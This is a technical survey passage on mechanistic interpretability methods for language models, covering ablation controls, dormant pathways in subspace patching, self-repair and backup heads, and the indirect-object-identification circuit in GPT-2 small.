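On a simple copying task, Huang measured the effect of each of the 144 heads with the faulty code and with a corrected version. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their five most important heads did not overlap. On DistilGPT2 the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap. The mistake is easy to miss because the faulty code also changes the model's performance, so the resulting ranking looks normal. A short test catches it by checking that the intervention changes the chosen head's 64 entries before the multiplication and no others.

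### A metric that can still move

In the copying task, the prompt contains four common words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and the model should continue with the fourth. GPT-2 small did this correctly on 99.5% of 200 examples. Huang also tested it on sums of two numbers from 1 to 20, and it got 0.0% right.

Accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct token is the most probable one. At 0.0% accuracy can't fall, so every ablation looks harmless. Near 100% it falls only if the ablation changes which token is most probable. An ablation that lowers the correct token's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 leaves accuracy unchanged, because no other token can have a higher probability.

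Huang therefore ranked heads by the log-probability of the right answer, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. This log-probability averaged −0.83 on copying and −7.44 on the sums, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.44 and 0.0006. It can fall a long way from either value, but plain probability would be little better than accuracy on the sums because it starts close to the floor that Zhang and Nanda ran into.

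Log-probability also falls whenever an ablation moves probability to any other token. A drop can reflect general damage to the model as well as the loss of copying, so it still needs to be compared with a control.

### Held-out prompts and matched heads

When a researcher ranks 144 heads on a limited set of prompts, some heads come out near the top partly by chance, and measuring them on the same prompts would exaggerate their effects. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying examples and measured them on the other 100. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average (95% confidence interval 0.353 to 0.474), which cuts its probability by about a third. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves (a rank correlation of 0.974), so luck explains little of this result, though Huang used only one split.

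Removing almost any head might do some harm, so the 0.412 also needs a baseline. Huang drew five heads at random 1,000 times, and removing them had an average effect of 0.029 nats. Huang also made 1,000 draws from the same layers as the chosen five, excluding those five, and the average effect was 0.051 nats. This second control matters because the output of an early head feeds into many later computations, and four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers. No draw of either kind had an effect as large as that of the chosen heads, which gives a p-value of 0.001.

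The five heads had the largest effects on the first half of the examples, and the ranking barely changed on the second half, so a random draw of heads had almost no chance of beating them. The effect sizes are therefore more informative than the p-value. All these figures are averages over heads removed one at a time, so they don't show what happens when several heads are removed together.

*ObserverBench* (2026) uses a stricter comparison. It starts with 784 heads, ranks them by how much more they attend to the right value in the prompt than to distracting ones, and ablates only the top 32 on a separate set of prompts. Eight heads remain after this step. It pairs each of them with a control head from the same layer that shares its keys and values and has an output of similar length. Length matters because removing a long vector disturbs the residual stream more than removing a short one,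 whatever the vector encodes. On 256 fresh prompts, ablating the eight heads lowered the right answer's lead much more than ablating the controls did.

*ObserverBench* matches its control heads to the chosen heads on attention and output length, but not on the effect of ablating them. Choosing controls that damage the task equally when ablated would cancel the difference that the comparison is meant to measure.

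### Damage to an unrelated task

A head that the model needs for every task can also pass all of these checks. To test for this, Huang ablated the five copying heads on the sums and subtracted the resulting drop in performance from the drop on copying. The drop on the sums was about 0.273 nats, two thirds of the drop on copying, which left a difference of 0.139 nats. For random heads the difference averaged 0.011 nats, but it varied so much that it was at least as large as 0.139 in 7.8% of draws (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to doing one larger run, with 500 examples per task, and reporting the result whatever it was. In that run, ablating the copying heads again reduced copying performance more than either set of controls did, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

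Huang concludes that the heads have a real and repeatable effect on copying, but not one specific to it, and their location is consistent with this. Elhage and colleagues traced this kind of copying to a pair of heads in different layers, in which the later head uses the earlier one's output to find the token's previous occurrence. Three of Huang's five heads are in the first layer, where no head can use another's output, so they can't be the later head in such a pair. They may just prepare each token's vector for the rest of the model. Huang tested only zero ablation, which can exaggerate the damage.

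On DistilGPT2, by contrast, ablating the five chosen heads had a specific effect. It lowered the log-probability by 0.586 nats on copying and only about 0.09 on the sums (p = 0.001). One unrelated task is weak evidence for or against a specific effect, particularly when neither model can do that task. A drop on the sums shows that the ablation disturbed the output, but not that it removed a second ability. A task that the model performs well without copying would be a better control.

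*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how a reasonable control can still be too weak. Three language models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a sentence saying an expert had picked a certain option, always a wrong one. This cue made the models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the models' later explanations of their answers drew on the same internal signal. In one model, a direction in the internal vectors predicted the cue almost perfectly, and intervening along it had a clearly larger effect than intervening along a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the cue named.

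According to Eftekharizadeh, the equivalent control for a head is another head in the same layer that is about as important to the model in general. Huang's controls match the five heads in kind and layer but not in general importance, which is why ablating the five heads could have a much larger effect than ablating the controls without reliably harming copying more than other behavior.

### The right answer through a dormant pathway

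Each control so far compares the size of an effect with the size of a similar intervention's effect. An effect can pass them all and still depend on a route through the network that ordinary prompts never use. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, use the term "pathway exclusivity" for the assumption that patching opens no such route.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in subspace patching, where a researcher replaces only part of a component's activation. If $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the activations on two prompts and $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from A into B along $v$ gives

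$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\, v$$

This patch makes the activation match prompt A's along $v$ and leaves it unchanged in directions orthogonal to $v$. Researchers often find $v$ with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for the direction where patching best produces the intended change in the output.

Two directions that have no effect when patched separately can combine into one that changes the output when patched. One is disconnected, meaning that the activation along it differs between the prompts but no later part of the model uses it. The other is dormant, meaning that changing the activation along it would change the output, but the activation is the same on both prompts. If $v$ points halfway between them, the difference along the disconnected direction determines the size of the patch, and the patch also moves the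 activation along the dormant direction, which changes the output.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant (zero on every real input), and the third carries $x$ to the output. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the output we would get by replacing the stored number, even though the third unit still holds 1 and the extra 4 comes from the dormant unit.

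They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal to the later name movers whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to this task. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on that MLP's 3,072 hidden units, then on the whole residual stream after layer 8. Each patch was meant to make the model choose the wrong name. The table shows how far each one reduced the logit difference and how often it succeeded. A reduction above 100% means the model favours the wrong name on average.

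| What the patch replaced | MLP: reduction | MLP: answers flipped | Stream: reduction | Stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of that direction that later steps read | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The part that they don't read | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the residual stream, removing the part of the direction that the name movers' queries don't read hardly changes the effect. In the MLP, removing the unread part eliminates most of the effect, and patching the entire MLP slightly helps the model give the right answer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction works by activating a dormant pathway. They found a stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the search can find such a direction even when the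 MLP has learned nothing about names.

Comparing a patch along the MLP direction with a patch of the whole component, and with a patch of only the part that later steps read, exposed the problem. Testing on held-out data did not, because the direction still worked on sentences whose names, objects, places and templates differed from those in training.

### The reply and what remains agreed

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that testing a direction with its unread part removed would also reject good explanations. They apply this test to the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees does the copying. They calculate that the part of this unit's direction that affects the output moves the result from 1 to only 1.8, instead of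 to 5.

Their figure depends on leaving that part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output reaches 5 and the third unit passes. But the illusory direction passes too, because the output of this network depends on only one direction and both relevant parts lie along it, so the test doesn't distinguish them in the toy network. The output of the MLP in GPT-2 small can vary along 768 directions instead of one, so the test has a better chance of distinguishing them there. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the toy case, since rotating the hidden units swaps the two roles.

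Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from the MLP weak. The patch flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a null result, whereas patches in some of their own work flipped about 85%. They point out that a 50% reduction in logit difference can be trivial. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves and the answer stays the same. But GPT-2 small typically favours the right name by a logit difference of about 3.5, so a 46.7% reduction is far from trivial here. As Makelov and colleagues say, three components with that effect would together change the answer.

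This dispute is again partly about floor effects. When Wu and colleagues tried each head in layer 8 separately, none flipped any answers, although leaving heads 6 and 10 out of the full set did the most harm. They infer that the heads carry the signal jointly. That may be right, but the count of flipped answers would also be zero if each head shifted the logit difference only modestly.

Their objection to a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to make GPT-2 XL output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Training may have found a direction that only makes the model output one particular answer.

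The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main result, flipping about 70% of answers when they intervened on the residual stream and 4% when they intervened on the MLP. They accept that directions like the one in the MLP will be common, though they call this a fact about geometry rather than an illusion. Makelov and colleagues accept that DAS can find faithful directions, and recommend using it on the residual stream, which no earlier component can bypass, along with further checks. The two groups still dispute whether a pathway that is active only under intervention is evidence of how the model works.

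Potts, who co-wrote the reply, later co-wrote *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), which shows that the underlying problem is widespread. It found that several common interventions produce internal vectors unlike any that arise naturally. Even mixing natural vectors can do this. For example, if all natural vectors lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside that region. The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can activate units that are inactive on every natural input. Whether that matters depends on the claim, since a researcher who only wants to control the output may not care which pathway produces the effect.

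In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tried to measure how often a patch succeeds by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. They planted pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters and designed them to stay silent on all the test prompts. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of the successes of distributed alignment search (DAS) went through the planted pathways, as long as these pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. Checking whether the patched vector looked natural did not help identify the misleading patches, since they tended to be closer to natural vectors than the genuine patches were. Forcing later neurons back into their usual range and measuring how much of the effect disappeared worked better.

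When Liu and Chen applied this check to the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. The exception was a version of DAS barred from the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task failed the check. The low figure for standard interventions is only partly reassuring, because the check caught at most 2.6% of the misleading successes when each neuron in a planted pathway stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual. Liu and Chen also intervened on the residual stream rather than on single heads, so their figures don't measure how often ablating a head opens a dormant pathway.

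## Why direct attribution and ablation disagree about the same head

Direct logit attribution and ablation can give very different numbers for a head even when a researcher has computed both correctly, because ablation also changes what later components do. Let $a_h$ be the head's direct contribution to the logit difference. Let $a_c$ be a later component's contribution on the ordinary run and $a_c'$ its contribution once the researcher has replaced the head's output with zeros, both computed with the ordinary run's normalisation scale. The logit difference then falls by

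$$\text{drop} = a_h - \sum_{c}(a_c' - a_c) - N$$

where $N$ is the change caused by the final normalisation rescaling the stream. The first term is the direct effect with its sign reversed, and the rest is what passes through later steps. Among the four invented heads, removing B takes away a direct contribution of 3.0 but raises C's by 2.0, so the drop is 1.0, while D contributes nothing directly but removing it costs B and C their whole 3.5.

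Cases like D are unsurprising, but B is harder to explain. Removing a head that writes most of the answer should, if anything, do extra damage, because later components also lose one of their inputs. When those components instead compensate for part of the damage, researchers call it self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measure it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

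### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues compared the two measurements in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They computed each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. They then measured the layer's total effect by replacing its output with its output on other prompts.

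McGrath et al. expected ablation to measure a larger effect than direct attribution. For most prompts and layers it measured a smaller one, and the two measures correlated only weakly except in the late layers. To find out why, they recomputed every layer's direct effect after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention in layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute much more than before, while the other attention blocks hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew its heads.

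Many late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the leading token, and they also responded to the ablation, lowering it less when an attention block that promoted that token was removed. For ablated blocks in the middle of the model, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention's share of the compensation was larger after ablations in earlier layers, and by layer 23 nearly all of it came from the MLPs.

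Ablation can give the same score whether a later component cancels a block's output or replaces it when it is missing. Suppose an attention block writes $x$, and a later MLP writes $-x$ when $x$ is present and nothing otherwise. Ablating the block doesn't change the output, because $x$ never reached it. Now suppose a later block writes nothing when $x$ is present and writes $x$ when it is missing. Ablating the first block again changes nothing, but here the output contains $x$ with or without the ablation. A researcher has to look at the later components' contributions to tell these cases apart.

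### Single heads on ordinary text

An attention block contains many heads, so removing all of them might cause responses that removing one would not. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated heads one at a time. They also replaced the factual prompts with text from the Pile, a large and varied training dataset. They tested three Pythia models, three GPT-2 models and Llama-7B. A typical head has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so they concentrated on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest.

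In all seven models, ablating many of the later heads lowered the correct token's logit by less than the head's direct effect. The rest of the model usually compensated for part of the loss, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model recovered almost nothing, and on others the correct token's logit ended up higher than before the ablation. One head in Pythia-410M had large direct effects that showed no clear correlation with the change in logit when it was ablated. No correction factor can therefore convert one measurement into the other.

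Some of this repair needs no later component at all. Pythia models run the attention block and the MLP of each layer in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer, yet those heads showed self-repair too. Removing a head usually shrinks the normalisation scale, which enlarges the remaining contributions, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after the ablation, $\ell$ is the right token's original logit and the replacement output has no direct effect of its own, the logit changes by

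$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell - \frac{S}{S'}\,a_h$$

where $a_h$ now stands for the head's direct effect on that one logit. With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a scale ratio of 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale has made up more than half the loss.

In the ICML 2024 version of their paper, Rushing and Nanda put the contribution of normalisation at around 30% on average. This figure is rough, because they describe it in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in others as a share of the self-repair, and they cap each token's value between 0 and 100%. They treat it as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise estimate. It also applies to single logits, not logit differences. Replacing the logit of 15 in the example with a logit difference of 3.5 shrinks the first term from 0.30 to 0.07.

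They traced another part of the repair to individual MLP neurons that normally erase some of a head's output and stop doing so when the head is ablated. A few neurons can account for much of the effect. In Llama-7B, on more than 40% of the tokens examined, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP made up for at least a tenth of one late head's direct effect. But different neurons responded on different prompts, and many others changed slightly in both directions, so the model has no fixed set of repair neurons.

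### Copy suppression and backup heads

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains how one attention head, in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, produces this kind of repair. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components raise the logit of "love" because it has already appeared. Their output also shapes the head's query, which matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there. The head's output from that position lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more probable.

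The head's weights support this account. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. On general web text, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

This suppression leads to self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablation. If a researcher ablates the components that promote "love", the head's query no longer matches the earlier "love", so the head attends to it less and subtracts less from the model's prediction of "love". On the indirect-object task, McDougall and colleagues removed the three name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, and found that two suppression heads accounted for 39% of the compensation that followed.

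Backup heads also responded. They contribute little on an ordinary run but begin copying the right name when the name movers are removed. When the name movers promote a name, suppression heads attend to it more and backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers reverses both effects, and both changes favor the right name.

The explanation is less complete for backup heads. McDougall and colleagues removed only the direction that raises the correct name's logit from the name movers' output. Most backup heads hardly changed, so they must depend on something else that the name movers write.

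Compensation can also hide the effect of heads that lower the right answer's score. GPT-2 small has one suppression head in layer 10 and another in layer 11. When the layer-10 head is ablated, the repeated token remains a strong prediction, and the layer-11 head suppresses it more.

### Repair at different model sizes

Most of this evidence came from models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, and until recently nobody had compared model sizes under equal conditions. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. On indirect-object prompts, they ablated retrieval heads, which attend to the right name or link the repeated name to its first occurrence. They then used the formula at the start of this section to split the resulting drop between suppression heads and all the other components.

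In the first test, on GPT-2 XL, ablating ten retrieval heads caused 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, and the net response of all other heads and MLPs for 0.51. Normalisation contributed at most 0.21 logits, however many heads were ablated.

When ablations removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model recovered all of it and slightly more, while the 12-billion-parameter model was still missing 0.38 logits at the output. This is partly because suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the small model but only about 0.2 in the large one, so an ablation can reduce suppression by more in the small model.

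A further experiment removed about 0.8 logits and kept selected later heads at their ordinary outputs so that they could not respond. The table gives the resulting drop in the logit difference. A negative number means the ablation increased the correct name's lead.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Drop, all heads free | Drop, backup heads held | Drop, backup and suppression heads held |
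|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smaller models, someone who relied on ablation alone would conclude that the retrieval heads do nothing or are slightly harmful. When both groups of later heads are held fixed, the drop at 410M and 1B is close to the contribution removed, as we would expect if those groups had been compensating for the ablation.

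The results are harder to interpret in the larger models. At 12B, the remaining attention heads restored a net 0.07 logits, but holding the selected backup heads fixed increased the drop by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suspect that many heads respond in opposing directions and largely cancel out. They needed only one head to cover 90% of the positive response at 1B, but 34 at 12B. Holding some heads fixed while the rest respond is itself an intervention, which may explain why the drop at 2.8B reached twice the contribution removed.

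The downward trend in repair is fairly clear within this experiment, and it reportedly also appears in OPT, a second family of models. It may not hold for other tasks. On factual prompts, the Chinchilla model restored about 70% of what its middle layers lost, while Pythia-6.9B, a model of almost the same size, restored about a third in this experiment.

### Designed backup or by-product

Nobody ablates a model in ordinary use, so heads that served only as spares would waste parameters, even though the term "self-repair" suggests that training prepared the model for damage. Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small developed backup heads because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step and so favors models that can do without any one part. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still showed the Hydra effect. This shows that dropout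 is unnecessary, but it doesn't disprove the explanation, as McGrath and colleagues say it does, because dropout could still strengthen the effect in GPT-2. They conjecture that training occasionally breaks components by accident, which would have a similar result to dropout.

Several of the mechanisms are easier to see as by-products of normal processing than as responses specific to damage. Copy suppression improves predictions on ordinary text, and its response to an ablation follows from how it works. The normalisation has no function specific to damage either. Rushing and Nanda propose a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads may then be able to reduce the same error, so if the first is missing, the error is still there when a later one runs.

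Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make the strongest case that nothing switches on. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting this core signal, they varied it. At a dose $\lambda$ of 1, the core neuron had its ordinary value, at −1 it had its value on the opposite statement, and at 0 it was halfway between. They then measured how much each later unit $r$ supported the right verdict at each dose, and fitted a straight line:

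$$E_r(\lambda) = b_r + g_r\lambda$$

If $b_r = 0.5$ and $g_r = -1.5$, the unit contributes −1.0 logits on an ordinary run and +0.5 when the core signal is neutral. An experiment that compared only those two points would appear to show the unit adding 1.5 logits to compensate for the lost signal, although it responds to the core in the same way throughout. A true emergency backup's contribution would stay constant until enough of the signal was lost, and only then rise.

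Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response that was checked.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these units, though two intermediate doses can't rule out every other smooth curve. Ahmad and colleagues selected the units because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, on a single task, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about models in general. The straight line also doesn't explain why training produced the slope.

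Components' outputs often oppose each other even when nothing is ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to write a vector partly opposed to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern appears during pretraining. When they changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, so ablating the first layer would also remove some of that correction. But they did not find the pattern in GPT-2, where researchers first saw self-repair, so it can't explain self-repair in general.

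The by-product view fits the present evidence better for suppression, erasure and normalisation. Backup heads are still a puzzle, because nobody has shown how most of them help the model on ordinary text.

### Joint ablation and frozen components

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much ordinary ablation understates the importance of GPT-2 small's name movers because of redundancy. On their indirect-object prompts, the model favoured the right name by 2.57 logits, and removing all three name movers changed this margin by only 0.28. Removing the name movers along with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate ablations added together.

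Their method searches for backup heads by ablating every candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of heads, and ranks candidates by how much their effect grows. With the invented heads, ablating C causes a drop of 0.5 while B is present and 2.5 once B is removed, so the method identifies C as a backup for B. Ablating A has no effect in either case. If C had written nothing while B was present, A and C could have had identical results on every measurement of the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that this can happen for scores based on a head's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect.

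On GPT-2 small, their ranking put a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. When they instead removed sets of three other heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused, the backups ranked no better than chance. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of the name movers in particular. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that compensation in a vision model likewise depended on what the removed block had computed rather than on the size of the disturbance.

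Gong and colleagues call the backups dormant, while Ahmad and colleagues argue that the connection behind self-repair is already active. These claims are compatible. Head C may write almost nothing on an ordinary run because B's output suppresses it, and that dependence exists before anyone removes B.

A difference between the joint damage and the sum of the separate effects does not by itself establish repair. *Accordion* (2026), which studies a model that runs some of its layers twice, found that removing the second pass of three layers together did only a third as much damage as the sum of the separate removals. Repair would make the joint damage larger than the sum. The smaller joint damage is consistent with the layers depending on one another, and the paper declines to infer a compensation mechanism from it.

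Ablating components together can also do a lot of harm when none of them responds to the loss of another. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied two heads in the same layer of Pythia-14M, a very small model, that help it tell apart the senses of an ambiguous word. Early in training, ablating both heads did much more harm to that layer's representations than ablating either one. Heads in one layer run in parallel, so ablating one could not have changed the other's output. The two heads carried overlapping information. By the end of training, ablating one of them did nearly as much harm as ablating both, so the overlap had mostly gone.

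Freezing later components during an ablation helps show whether later heads compensate for the removed head or another head in the same layer overlaps with it. Freezing all later components only reproduces the direct effect, but freezing just the suspected backup heads tests whether changes in their output compensate for the ablation. Gong and colleagues did this after removing the name movers, and the lead for the correct name fell sharply. If the cause had been overlap between two heads in the same layer, freezing would not have lowered the lead, because there would have been no change in output to block.

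A near-zero ablation effect therefore shows that a head is idle only if its direct contribution is also small and joint ablations rule out that it is a dormant backup. Ablating the name movers in GPT-2 small has little effect despite their large direct contributions, because the model depends on a larger group of heads that includes the backups.

Finding that group is difficult when its members aren't already known. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for backups to the circuits that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things. It deleted each circuit's connections, reran the search on the rest of the network and found no compact replacement. That makes a compact backup unlikely, but the paper notes that its search could have missed a backup spread over many more connections. The 34 responding heads in Pythia-12B suggest that larger models may have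 such backups.

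## All three kinds of evidence in one circuit: indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues combined attention patterns, output measurements and interventions to explain how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads that finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Each head belongs to the circuit only at the token positions where it performs its step, so the circuit covers 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs.

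### Working backwards from the answer

They began at the output and looked for heads that affect the logit difference directly rather than through other heads. They replaced each head's output at the last token with its output on a version of the sentence that has three unrelated names, so no name is the right answer. They held the other heads at their recorded values but let the MLPs recompute, so this version of path patching also counts effects that pass through MLPs as direct. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (numbered layer.head, both from 0) lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

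Attention patterns then suggested what the first three heads were doing. From the last token, the heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads copy whichever name they attend to, and called them name movers.

Wang and colleagues tested the guess in two ways. Across 500 examples, the more a head attended to a name, the more its output pointed in the direction that raises that name's logit (a correlation above 0.81). For the second test, they took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, passed it through the head's value and output matrices as if the head attended only there, and checked whether the name was among the five tokens with the highest scores. The name was in the top five over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The two suppression heads, 10.7 and 11.10, scored 98% on this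 test when the researchers reversed the sign of their output, and the paper calls them negative name movers.

Wang and colleagues then worked backward to explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". They looked for heads that influence the name movers' queries. They left out the values, which the copying test seemed to explain, and the keys, because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its position probably holds little information about the task. Using path patching, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched all four at once, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named these heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject.

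These heads attend mainly to the second "John", but what they write there could be the name itself or the place where it first occurred. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the signal about position took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, and reversing the signal about the name took it to 1.77. Reversing both gave −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The results roughly fit a sum,

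$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed name signal. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name.

The position signal had to come from earlier heads, since S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John". Patching their value inputs revealed two kinds of head that act at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the token after it. Altering the position signal in these heads' outputs produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the repeated name without moving it produced less than 8%. Patching the induction heads' keys revealed previous-token heads, which write information about the preceding token at each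 position.

| Class of head | Intervention: what it affects | Attention: where it reads | Output: what it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | Raise the logit difference directly | The names, mostly the indirect object | Copies of names, from the weights |
| Negative name movers (10.7, 11.10) | Lower the logit difference directly | The names | Names with the sign reversed, from the weights |
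| S-inhibition (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | Steer the name movers' queries | The subject's second mention | Position and name signals, from patching |
| Duplicate-token (0.1, 3.0; less clearly 0.10) | Feed the S-inhibition heads | The subject's first mention | A position signal, from patching |
| Induction (5.5, 6.9; less clearly 5.8, 5.9) | Feed the S-inhibition heads | The token after the first mention | A position signal, from patching |
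| Previous-token (2.2, 4.11) | Supply the induction heads' keys | The preceding token | No separate output test |

The evidence is strongest for the name movers, where an intervention, an attention pattern and a test on the weights all support the same description. It is weaker for heads closer to the input. Wang and colleagues checked the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads on random sequences, where most of them attended as expected, but ran out of time to examine the duplicate-token heads' weights. In other settings, an induction head predicts the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, but in this circuit its output serves as a pointer to a position, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

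The remaining eight heads are backup name movers, which they added after removing all three name movers and finding that the logit difference fell by only 5%. They chose these heads by an arbitrary cut-off of 2%, and not all of them fit the name. Head 11.2 mostly promotes the subject's name, and 9.7 attends to the subject's second mention and pushes that name down instead of copying the correct one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* leaves 9.7 and 9.0 out of an experiment on name movers 9.6 and 9.9, because heads in the same layer can't affect each other.

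The circuit also keeps every MLP. Removing the first one reverses the model's preference between the names, and removing all the later ones together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore show how information moves between positions, but much of the processing at each position remains unexplained.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Evidence about individual heads can't show that the list is complete. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the circuit as a whole. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when they replace every head outside circuit $C$ with its mean on the three-name sentences, and let $M$ be the full model. Faithfulness compares the two:

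$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$$

The full model's logit difference is 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of it.

That figure is less impressive beside the result for a simpler circuit that they used as a baseline. The simpler circuit has only 13 heads, with no backup heads, no negative name movers and none of the less clear heads in the table, yet its score differs from the full model's by just 0.1. If faithfulness were the only test, the smaller circuit would be the better one.

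Completeness explains why they preferred the larger one. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and needs only one of them. Either circuit alone would be perfectly faithful, but it would be half of the explanation. The two cases come apart if we remove the first circuit from the model, because the second still gives the answer. The completeness test therefore removes a set of heads $K$ from both the proposed circuit and the full model, and asks whether they still match:

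$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

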